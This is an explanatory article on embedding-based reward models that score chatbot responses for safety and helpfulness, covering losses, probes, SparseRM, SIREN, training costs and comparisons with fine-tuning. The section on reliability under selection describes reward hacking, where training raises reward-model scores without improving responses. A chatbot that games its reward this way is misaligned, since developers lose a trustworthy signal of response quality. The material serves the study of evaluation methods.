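# Embedding-based reward models for rating the safety and helpfulness of chatbot responses, and how reliable they are

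## What is an embedding-based reward model?

An embedding-based reward model is a small trained model that rates a chatbot's responses. Its input is not the text of a response but an embedding, the vector of numbers that a large language model computes to represent the text. Its output is a score meant to track how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use such scores to train chatbots, choose among candidate answers, and catch harmful answers before a user sees them. The usual scoring methods run a second large language model over every response, which is slow and expensive. An embedding-based reward model replaces that second model with a far smaller one.

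### Why one response gets two scores

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two OpenAI models' answers to a user who asks what current, battery and length of wire are needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. o3 gave the figures and a list of parts. GPT-5, a later model, withheld the figures, pointed the user to fireworks safety standards and the manufacturer's datasheet, and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier. o3's answer would probably be more useful to a licensed technician, but also to somebody building a bomb. A single score for overall quality hides how helpfulness was weighed against safety, so developers often score the two separately.

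The standard tool for scoring responses is a reward model. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, describes the usual form. The input is a response together with its prompt and any earlier turns, and the output is one number. The model is trained on choices by annotators, who each write a prompt, see two responses and pick the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which links these choices to scores, the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. A single score can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores.

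Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses these scores to train the chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a loop in which the chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2 because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model might do badly on both. The results support this only moderately. On Meta's safety pairs, the safety model agreed with the annotators 64.5% of the time, barely more than the helpfulness model's 62.8%. On the pairs where annotators saw a large difference, the figures were 94.3% and 89.9%, so the safety model made just over half as many errors. Pairwise choices are also limited because the preferred response can still be unsafe, as it was in the 35% of safety pairs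 where both responses were unsafe.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on different kinds of data. For helpfulness, the company assembled 66,000 pairs of responses and used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of human annotators to pick the better response. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek-AI kept only the pairs with a clear winner. For safety, the company used 106,000 prompts, each with a response labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and trained the reward model on one response at a time. These labels set a fixed threshold for safety, which pairwise comparisons don't provide. The helpfulness score covers only the final answer, while the safety score also covers the chatbot's written reasoning, which can contain harmful material too.

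DeepSeek used either a helpfulness score or a safety score for each query, depending on which dataset the query came from. Yuan and colleagues compute both scores for the same response, each between 0 and 1, and multiply them. A response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets 0, while one that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6. A refusal can get a decent helpfulness score if it gives a reason and offers an alternative.

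### Embeddings and the frozen backbone

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, then updates the vector through a series of layers that add information from earlier tokens. By the last layer, the vector at the final token contains information about the whole prompt and response. The language model normally uses this vector to predict the next token, but an embedding-based reward model uses it to predict a rating.

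Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) described and argued for this approach in *Reusing Embeddings*. They used Gemma 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, to turn each text into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, which they saved. They then trained a head, a small model with fewer than 600,000 parameters, to turn each embedding into a score. Gemma was a frozen backbone, meaning that its weights stayed fixed while the head trained. With 10,000 training samples, training the head took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Gemma itself took 79 minutes on a graphics card.

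They also argue that getting the embedding requires no extra computation, because the chatbot already computes it while writing the response. This is true only when the reward model uses the chatbot's own embeddings. In their experiments, Gemma 2B and two other models wrote the responses, but Gemma 2B embedded all of them, so the other two models' responses needed an extra pass through Gemma. A company that rents a chatbot over the internet would also need the provider to return the embeddings along with the text.

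Next-token training does not guarantee that the embedding records whether advice is sound or dangerous in a form that a small head can use. Whether it does must be tested, and probably depends a good deal on the backbone. A frozen backbone may already have been trained on human preferences. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a head on precomputed last-token embeddings, but its backbone is an existing reward model with the old head removed, so part of its accuracy comes from the earlier fine-tuning. A harder test of the idea starts from a general language model, as *OR Else* (2026) does by putting a head of about one million parameters on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B.

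A reward model can compute several scores from one embedding. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, fitted a linear layer to saved embeddings to produce 19 ratings per response, including helpfulness and safety. A second small network uses the prompt to weight each rating, so safety can count heavily when a prompt invites harm and hardly at all for a maths problem. The backbone that produced the embeddings was also a former reward model.

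Embedding-based reward models are closely related to probes, and the 2024 paper calls its first step "linear probing". A probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's hidden states (its internal vectors), usually to give a yes-or-no label such as harmful or safe. The two work in nearly the same way. The main difference is that probes learn from and output labels, while embedding-based reward models work with preferences and graded scores. Findings about probes therefore apply more easily to safety ratings than to helpfulness ratings, because helpfulness is rarely a yes-or-no matter.

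### Five kinds of evaluator

Embedding-based reward models compete with four other ways of rating a text.

| Evaluator | Trained part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-based reward model | A small head; the backbone stays frozen | Embedding of prompt and response | One score, or several |
| Fine-tuned reward model | The head and the language model's own weights, fully or through small add-on adapters | Text of prompt and response | Usually one score |
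| Small encoder classifier | An encoder of 150 to 400 million parameters | Text of the prompt, the response or both | A label with a probability, or a ranking score |
| Guard model | A language model, on labelled safety examples | A safety policy and the conversation | A written label, often with a category of harm |
| LLM judge | Nothing; the criteria sit in its instructions | Instructions, the user's prompt, and one or two responses | A written rating, label or choice, often with reasons |

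Encoders, such as BERT, are an older type of language model that processes a text in both directions at once and does not write replies. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned encoders of 150 and 400 million parameters to label chatbot responses as harmful or safe. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained encoders with as few as 400 million parameters to rank responses by preference.

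Guard models are language models specialised for moderation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of them that the Qwen team at Alibaba trained on 1.19 million examples. Given a policy and a conversation, the model writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and names the category of harm. For responses, it also writes whether the chatbot refused. The "controversial" label is for content that some applications would treat as safe and others as unsafe. A streaming variant has a classification head that labels the text token by token while the chatbot is still writing, so its structure is closer to a probe than to the other models in the family.

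An LLM judge needs no training of its own. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions that tell a general language model to compare two answers, explain its assessment, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie, while disregarding the order and length of the answers. Because the instructions contain the criteria, the same model can serve as a different judge when given different instructions. Several of the safety judges that Jeon and colleagues compare are general models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, applying published grading schemes.

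For all of these evaluators, it matters whether a result is about rating prompts or rating responses. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the chatbot refuses, the prompt is unsafe but the response is safe. An evaluator that detects dangerous prompts well won't necessarily detect dangerous responses, and much of the published evidence is about prompts.

### The measures

The usual measure of a reward model's scores is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the response people preferred gets the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%, and the realistic ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree with each other. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which many reward-model experiments use.

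Labels need other measures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a classifier flags 60, of which 40 really are harmful.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 40 of 60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false negative rate is the share it passes as safe, here 20%. For a safety filter this is often the number to worry about.
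- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73. Some studies average the F1 of the harmful class with that of the safe class, which would lift the same classifier to 0.86.

Accuracy is nearly useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of the responses, and this one is right on 97%.

All of these measures depend on where the developer sets the threshold for flagging, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When harm is rare, a classifier with a high AUROC can still be a poor filter. For example, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an AUROC of roughly 0.9 or better. On the same 1,000 responses,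 50 of them harmful, it would flag 45 harmful ones and 95 safe ones, for a precision of about a third.

Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two judges each flag 10 of 100 responses, with 5 flagged by both. Neither flags 85, so they agree on 90%. But two judges flagging 10% at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The measure is called Cohen's kappa for two raters and Fleiss' kappa for more. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can make LLM judges look far more consistent than they are when one label dominates.

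A low kappa doesn't show why two judges disagree. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports a test in which two LLM judges rated the same 3,534 medical chatbot responses. They agreed on 67%, with a kappa of 0.19. GPT-5.4-nano was the stricter judge in nearly all the disagreements. It called 1,147 responses unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 called safe, and the reverse happened 15 times. The two may well rank the responses in much the same order but use different thresholds for calling a response unsafe.

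### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a reward model reliable may have any of three claims in mind.

The most modest claim of reliability for a reward model is that it agrees with labels from the same source as its training data, on examples kept out of training. Touvron and colleagues set aside 1,000 examples from each batch of annotations to test this. *OR Else* reports 60–61% pairwise accuracy, but on the pairs the head was trained on, so the figure does not support even this claim. The source of the labels also matters. Sun and colleagues took theirs from golden reward models, which are existing reward models whose scores stand in for human judgments. This makes large experiments easier to run, but agreement with a golden reward model shows agreement with people only to the extent that the golden model predicts their judgments correctly.

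A stronger claim is that the model stays accurate on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source than its training data. Jeon and colleagues tested their encoders on 42,899 responses to prompts from two benchmarks that were not in the training set. The data can also shift when the chatbot itself is updated. Each time Meta improved its chatbot, the chatbot's responses changed, and Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those it has seen. So they collected new preferences on the latest version's responses before each further round of training.

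The hardest requirement for a reward model is that high scores still indicate good responses when responses are selected for their scores. The simplest selection method, Best-of-N, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Because every score contains some error, the selected response tends to be one that the model overrates, especially as N grows. Reinforcement learning applies stronger selection because it trains the chatbot itself to produce responses that score well. Researchers call it reward hacking when this raises scores without improving the responses. DeepSeek-AI used its preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. A reward model can do well on new data from many sources and still fail under selection, because pairwise accuracy is an average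 over ordinary responses, while selection favours the unusual ones that the model overrates.

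## How is one built and trained?

An embedding-based reward model starts from a frozen backbone and a set of responses that people, or another model, have compared or labelled. The developer then goes through five steps:

1. Join the prompt and the response in the backbone's usual chat format and run the backbone over them once. Every layer produces a vector for every token.
2. Choose which layer or layers to read.
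3. Reduce the token vectors to one vector, the embedding, and save it.
4. Train a head to turn embeddings into scores that fit the comparisons or labels.
5. To rate a new response, compute its embedding in the same way and run the head on it.

Only step 4 changes weights. The developer runs the first three steps once per response and can then train any number of heads on the saved vectors. Sun and colleagues saved embeddings of ten responses to each of 40,000 prompts for their harmlessness task. Those 400,000 vectors of 2,048 numbers each take up about 3.3 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

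### Choosing a layer and pooling the tokens

Embeddings from a middle layer may work better than those from the last layer, which is the obvious choice. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, to label prompts and responses as harmful or safe. The middle layers did best, with an average F1 of about 79%. The usual explanation is that early layers mostly record words and grammar, middle layers record meaning, and the last layers shift towards predicting the next token.

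The choice of layer matters less for some tasks. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to tell whether a model's solution to a maths problem was correct, and got about 80% accuracy from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A developer is probably better off testing a few layers on held-out data than relying on a general rule.

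The simplest way to get one vector per response is to take the last token's, as *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. Jiao and colleagues instead average the vectors of all the tokens, so they can easily rate a half-written response by averaging the tokens so far and running the same head. But averaging can dilute a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens of a 400-token response contain the dangerous instructions, they make up only 5% of the average, although the vectors of later tokens also carry some information about them. If the average includes the prompt's tokens, a harmful question can also affect the embedding of a polite refusal.

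Guo and colleagues train a linear head that learns how much each token should count. For each token, the head computes a reward *r* and a weight *g* between 0 and 1, and the response's score is the weighted average Σ*gr* / Σ*g*. For example, if three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 1.95 / 1.5 = 1.3, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. In the examples they examined, the tokens with the most extreme contributions included numbers, the word "answer" and the marker that ends the response. The head takes input from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B but has only about 270,000 parameters. Using only four layers lowered the average accuracy of the selected answers on three maths benchmarks from 74.6% to 74.5%.

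### Three kinds of head

A linear head multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, it has 2,049 parameters. It works only if good and bad responses differ along a single direction in the space of embeddings.

A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network that can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. Sun and colleagues used one with three layers of weights and 256 hidden units. With 256 units in each of two hidden layers, the count is:

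- 2,048 × 256 + 256 = 524,544 parameters in the first layer
- 256 × 256 + 256 = 65,792 in the second
- 256 + 1 = 257 in the last

The head has 590,593 parameters, which agrees with the reported figure of fewer than 0.6 million. Nearly 90% of them are in the first layer, so the size of the head depends mostly on the length of the embedding. Using a backbone with embeddings twice as long would almost double its size.

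The third option is boosted decision trees, which Sun and colleagues trained with a standard package called LightGBM. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers in the embedding, such as whether the 713th is above 0.2, and each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. The score is the sum of their outputs. Trees train very quickly and work well with default settings. But a single number in an embedding seldom means much by itself, so the trees need many tests to approximate a direction that a linear head represents directly.

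### Learning from preferences and from labels

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the head's scores fit the data. For a pair in which the annotator preferred response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry loss is −ln σ(*s*ᴀ − *s*ʙ), where *s*ᴀ and *s*ʙ are the two scores. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) converts their difference into the probability that the annotator prefers A.

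Suppose the head gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 0.69 probability that the annotator prefers A. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the annotator did prefer A, and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the annotator preferred B. Training adjusts the head to reduce the average loss. For each pair, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability that the head assigned to the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the head already gets right with confidence therefore hardly change it.

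The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), which applies the same loss to a fine-tuned reward model, notes that adding a constant to every score changes nothing. If both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, the head can add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. So without further calibration, a filter can't use a score of 1.2 to decide whether a response is safe enough to show.

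Cross-entropy, the usual loss for safe/unsafe labels, does fix the scale. It treats σ(*s*) as the probability that a single response is safe, so the loss is −ln σ(*s*) for a safe response and −ln(1 − σ(*s*)) for an unsafe one. If A is safe and B is unsafe, the same two scores give a loss of 0.26 for A and 0.91 for B. B's loss is high even though the head ranked the two correctly, because a score of 0.4 means a 60% chance of being safe. Training reduces B's loss by pushing its score below zero, which makes zero a natural threshold.

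### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model can be trained on preference pairs as an ordinary classifier, though the Bradley–Terry loss seems the natural choice.

Statisticians designed the Bradley–Terry model to rank players who meet many times. It suits public chatbot rankings, one of which compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, with each chatbot in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward-model data, each response usually appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for it. The method still works because the head computes scores from embeddings, so each comparison also affects the scores of other responses with similar embeddings. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that, with enough comparisons, the differences between a neural-network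 head's scores approach the true differences. The proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding. More comparisons can't recover a detail that the backbone has lost, such as the one that makes a piece of advice dangerous.

Their main argument is that a reward model used for best-of-N only needs to rank responses correctly, because best-of-N keeps the response with the highest score. Cubing every score, for example, would leave the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged. Predicting the probability of each preference correctly is harder and unnecessary for this purpose.

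One way to train a model to rank responses is to split each preference pair into two separate examples, with the preferred response labeled 1 and the rejected one labeled 0. Any standard classifier can learn to predict these labels from single embeddings. Its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), serves as the score, where *p* is the predicted probability of a 1. The labels are crude, since a mediocre response that was preferred to a terrible one gets a 1, but the classifier estimates the chance that a response would be preferred to a typical alternative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a better response has a higher chance of being preferred to any given alternative, so it also has a higher chance on average, as long as the responses being ranked are compared with the same pool of alternatives. Best-of-N meets this condition because it ranks responses to the same prompt, which share a pool.

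The argument applies less well to reinforcement learning, where the size of the scores matters as well as their order. If one chatbot's responses always score 2, and another's score 0 half the time and 3 the other half, the first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Cubing the scores keeps them in the same order but changes the averages to 8 and 13.5, so training would favour the second chatbot.

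Sun, Shen and Ton tested the idea in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models to write responses and golden reward models to simulate annotators. The simulated annotators chose wrongly in 5% to 38% of pairs. Each trained head then picked the best of 500 responses, and the researchers measured the quality of its pick. The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley–Terry heads, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their picks worsened less as errors increased. Error rates in real preference data are probably nearer the top of the tested range, given how often annotators disagree. The test also seems fair to Bradley–Terry, because the simulated errors followed the curve the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

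The paper's formal guarantee supports classifiers less strongly than its experiments do, because it requires the trained model to match more than 85% of the annotators' choices. If annotators choose wrongly more than 15% of the time, even a model that always picks the better response can't do that. So the support for using classifiers on noisy data, where they are supposed to help most, comes only from experiments.

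Liu and colleagues found contrary evidence when they trained the same small head with different losses and measured pairwise accuracy on SafeRLHF (safety preferences), Red-Teaming (responses to hostile prompts), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Loss | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 86.3% |
| Bradley–Terry | 94.0% | 88.7% | 91.4% |
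| Margin | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |

The margin loss, max(0, γ − (*s*ᴀ − *s*ʙ)), falls to zero once the preferred response, A, leads by a chosen margin γ. Cross-entropy did much worse than either pairwise loss. This may be because the labels were clean, as accuracies above 90% suggest. Sun, Shen and Ton also found Bradley–Terry ahead when labels were clean. The small training sets, of about 1,000 pairs, may also have contributed. Neither explanation has been tested directly. When Guo and colleagues compared losses on maths and reasoning answers, which are either right or wrong, cross-entropy did best on average. It is the natural choice for labels of that kind. For preference pairs, it seems sensible to try both cross-entropy and a pairwise loss, and to expect more from a cross-entropy classifier when the annotators are unreliable.

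Sun, Shen and Ton also question comparing only responses to the same prompt. Two random answers from one chatbot to the same question are often about equally good, so an annotator's choice between them is close to random. Answers to different questions tend to differ more in quality. In their experiments, training on these cross-prompt pairs produced better heads, especially when the answers to each prompt were alike. A golden reward model can easily label such pairs because it scores every response. It is less clear that a person could sensibly judge whether a recipe is better than a proof. The golden model's scores may not be comparable across prompts either if it was trained only on same-prompt pairs.

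### Choosing what to read

A head can use the whole embedding or only the parts that relate to the rating. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) gives reason to expect that using only those parts helps when data are scarce. With *n* comparisons and an embedding of *d* numbers, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to *d*/*n*. If only *k* of the numbers matter, it is proportional to (*k*/*n*) × ln(*d*/*k*). For *d* = 2,048 and *k* = 100, *k* × ln(*d*/*k*) is about 302, so leaving constants aside, the same precision might take about a seventh of the comparisons.

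#### SparseRM

Liu and colleagues choose directions in the embedding with the help of a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary of directions. Many of the directions correspond to something a person can name. The method works as follows:

1. Run both responses of each training pair through the frozen backbone and take the last token's vector from one layer.
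2. Pass the vectors through the sparse autoencoder and record which dictionary items are active.
3. For each item, subtract the share of rejected responses that activate it from the share of preferred responses that do. An item active in 30% of preferred and 10% of rejected responses gets 0.2.
4. Keep the 128 items that most favour preferred responses and the 128 that most favour rejected ones.
5. Project the original vector onto these 256 directions, which gives 256 numbers, and train a head on them with the margin loss.

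SparseRM's head has one hidden layer of 512 units and about 132,000 parameters. Liu and colleagues compared it with fine-tuned models that each had 39 to 108 million trainable parameters. With Gemma-2-9B as the backbone, SparseRM was the most accurate of the five models on TruthfulQA and beat most of the others on the two safety datasets.

Selecting the directions improves accuracy only slightly. When Liu and colleagues projected onto random directions instead, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.9 points. A head that took the whole vector as input, without a sparse autoencoder, scored 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%, matching or slightly beating SparseRM. Information about preferences seems to be spread widely through the embedding, so almost any reasonable set of directions captures most of it.

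Liu and colleagues argue that the benefit appears on new kinds of text. They asked a chatbot to write a good and a bad answer to each question, used the reward model to discard pairs where the supposedly good answer scored lower, and trained the chatbot on the rest. They then measured how often the chatbot assigned a higher probability to the better answer in a test pair. On SafeRLHF, the result was 78.1% with no filtering, 78.7% with the whole-vector head as the filter and 79.9% with SparseRM. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other datasets. But the safety tests used 1,000 examples, so a figure near 79% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and SparseRM's 1.2-point lead over the whole-vector head could easily be chance.

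A clearer advantage is that a person can look up what the chosen directions respond to. *SparseRM* (2025), an extended version of the paper, lists four of the top ten for TruthfulQA: "WRONG, untrue remarks", "Negation or disagreement", "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "Concluding or summarizing statements". It presents all four as signs that the backbone judges whether statements are correct. The first fits that interpretation well, but the last looks more like a feature of style that happens to occur with true answers in this dataset. A developer who saw it would have good reason to test the reward model on true answers written in another style.

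SparseRM also needs a sparse autoencoder that has already been trained for the backbone. For Gemma-2-9B, Liu and colleagues could use only layers 9, 20 and 31, and they say the best of these, layer 31, may not be the best layer overall. SparseRM's small parameter count doesn't reflect the compute needed to train the autoencoder.

#### SIREN

Jiao and colleagues built SIREN, a probe that labels prompts and responses as harmful or safe but does not rate helpfulness. It selects individual numbers, or neurons, from every layer of a language model.

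SIREN first averages each layer's vectors over the tokens and trains a linear probe on each layer. The loss is cross-entropy plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to make the probe drop neurons that add little. SIREN then rescales the absolute weights in each layer to sum to 1 and keeps the neurons with the largest weights until their running total passes a threshold. If the rescaled weights are 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, and the threshold is 0.6, it keeps the first two neurons. On Llama-3.2-1B, SIREN kept 571 of 32,706 neurons at a threshold of 0.6 and 4,214 at 0.9.

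Next, SIREN weights the layers by how well their probes did on validation data. A layer's weight is its F1 minus the worst layer's F1, divided by the difference between the best and the worst. With F1 scores of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.79, three layers would get weights of 0, 0.67 and 1, so the worst layer drops out. SIREN multiplies the selected neurons' activations by these weights, joins them into one long vector, and trains a multilayer perceptron on it. The perceptron can learn to rescale its inputs, so the layer weights mainly affect where training starts, but they raised the average F1 by 1.3 points on both backbones tested.

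The selected neurons show only part of where a model keeps information about harm, because when two neurons carry nearly the same signal, an L1 penalty often keeps one and drops the other. This does little damage to the classifier, but it would mislead anyone who took the selection as an explanation of how the backbone works.

### How long training takes

Sun and colleagues timed several reward models on the same task, training on 10,000 samples and evaluating on 4,000. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

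| Reward model | Ordinary processor | Tesla V100 graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on embeddings | 8 seconds | – |
| Three-layer network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | – | 4,755 seconds |

Training the small network was 170 times as fast as fine-tuning Gemma, and training LightGBM was nearly 600 times as fast. These ratios leave out the time spent computing the embeddings. In the 2024 paper, Sun, Shen and Ton report that embedding 1.4 million responses with Gemma 2B took around 16 hours on V100 cards, or about 24 responses per second. At that rate, embedding 14,000 samples would take almost 10 minutes if each is a single response, or 19 minutes if each is a pair. For someone who wants one reward model and has no saved embeddings, including this step makes the small network roughly four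 to eight times as fast as fine-tuning.

The larger savings come from reusing the embeddings. With these stored on disk, Sun and colleagues trained and evaluated 6,000 LightGBM heads in 4.9 hours and 6,000 small networks in 17.3 hours on one 128-core server. This speed makes it practical to test many losses, data sizes and noise levels, or to average the scores of ten heads. A more elaborate head takes more compute to train. SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters on Qwen3-4B, and Jiao and colleagues needed six hours on an A100, a faster card than the V100, to train it with data drawn from about 237,000 texts.

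### Are the embeddings free?

Sun and colleagues' claim that embeddings require no extra computation is very nearly true when the scorer can read the chatbot's own hidden states. SIREN can do this with hooks, small pieces of code that copy the hidden states out of each layer as the chatbot runs, leaving only the head to compute.

A separate backbone must process the whole prompt and response from the beginning. This is faster than writing the response, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, but it takes as much computation as running a fine-tuned reward model of the same size. The embedding-based model therefore saves time in training but almost none when rating a response, unless several heads share the embedding. Sun, Shen and Ton spent 16 hours on each separate pass and needed one for each of six response-writing models on each of two datasets, or around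 190 hours in total.

For closed models, Guo and colleagues tested training their head on logits instead of hidden states. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token, and some providers have made them available. On a set of maths problems, the average accuracy of the selected answers was 52.8% with logits, down from 57.5% with hidden states, so using logits kept part of the benefit. They also point out that each chatbot needs its own head, because a head trained on one model's hidden states doesn't work on another's. Updating the chatbot can also make an existing head unreliable. A reward model that takes text as input doesn't have this problem, although it can still become less accurate when the chatbot's style changes.

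Even with full access to the chatbot, the embeddings it produces while generating a response may differ from the ones used in training. A deployed chatbot often has a long system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, which affects the hidden states of every later token. A head trained on embeddings without those instructions may score the same response differently when they are present. It is safest to collect the training embeddings from the chatbot as it will actually run.

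Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem because it changes the chatbot's weights at every step, so its hidden states drift away from those the head was trained on. The developer can instead take the embeddings from a frozen copy of the original chatbot, but this requires an extra pass. Many training setups already run such a copy over every response to measure how far the chatbot has moved from where it started, and in those setups the embeddings require almost no extra computation.

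## How does it compare with fine-tuning the whole language model?

Freezing the backbone saves a great deal of training time. The drop in accuracy depends mostly on how much preference data the developer has and how clean the data are. With plenty of clean data, fine-tuning the language model is usually more accurate. With a few thousand pairs, or very noisy ones, a small head on frozen embeddings does about as well and sometimes better. The drop also seems smaller for harmlessness than for helpfulness, though only one experiment tests that directly.

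### The same backbone, frozen and fine-tuned

Sun and colleagues ran that experiment with prompts from the Helpful and Harmless parts of Anthropic-HH. They generated responses with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and used golden reward models to label the preferred response in each pair. They then trained heads on Gemma 2B's embeddings with between 500 and 10,000 pairs, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma 2B for comparison. Because Gemma 2B was tested both frozen and fine-tuned, the comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning fairly well.

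Sun and colleagues also varied the quality of the labels. In four conditions, the simulated annotators chose the worse response in about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% of pairs, and they erred more often when the two responses had similar scores. The results were:

- On Harmless, the heads consistently matched the fine-tuned models.
- On Helpful, they trailed fine-tuned Gemma 2B, which gained more from extra pairs and cleaner labels.
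- With few pairs or very noisy labels, they did as well as the fine-tuned models or better.
- They beat fine-tuned GPT-2 in every condition, and their results varied less from run to run.

The pattern held for responses from all three models. Sun and colleagues plot the scores but don't tabulate them, so the gap for helpfulness is hard to quantify.

Noisy labels have nearly the same effect as having few labels. If errors fell at random, a label from an annotator who is wrong 45% of the time would carry only about 1% as much information as a label from one who is wrong 5% of the time, so 10,000 pairs in the noisiest condition would carry about as much information as 100 in the cleanest. A small head has less capacity to fit the errors, which probably explains why noisy labels hurt it less.

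Real preference data are less noisy than the conditions that suit the heads best. Two annotators who each err independently on 25% of pairs would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them, which is close to the 63% agreement reported for Anthropic's data. Real annotators are therefore closest to the 30% condition. Few developers would pay for labels as noisy as those in the 40% and 45% conditions, though these conditions are useful as stress tests.

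A more serious limit is that the experiment doesn't measure agreement with people, because golden reward models supplied the labels for both training and testing. Golden reward models are also language models with heads, so another language model's embeddings may be better for predicting their scores than for predicting people's ratings. For instance, the experiment doesn't rule out that the golden model for harmlessness mostly rewarded refusals, in which case a head could match it by detecting refusals.

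### What happens with more data

Sun and colleagues used at most 10,000 training pairs. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) used up to 400,000 from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets, using the chat version of Gemma 2B. They tested on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two out-of-distribution sets: HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human choices between chatbot answers.

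| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned, with text-generation loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned, with text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
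| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned, with text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

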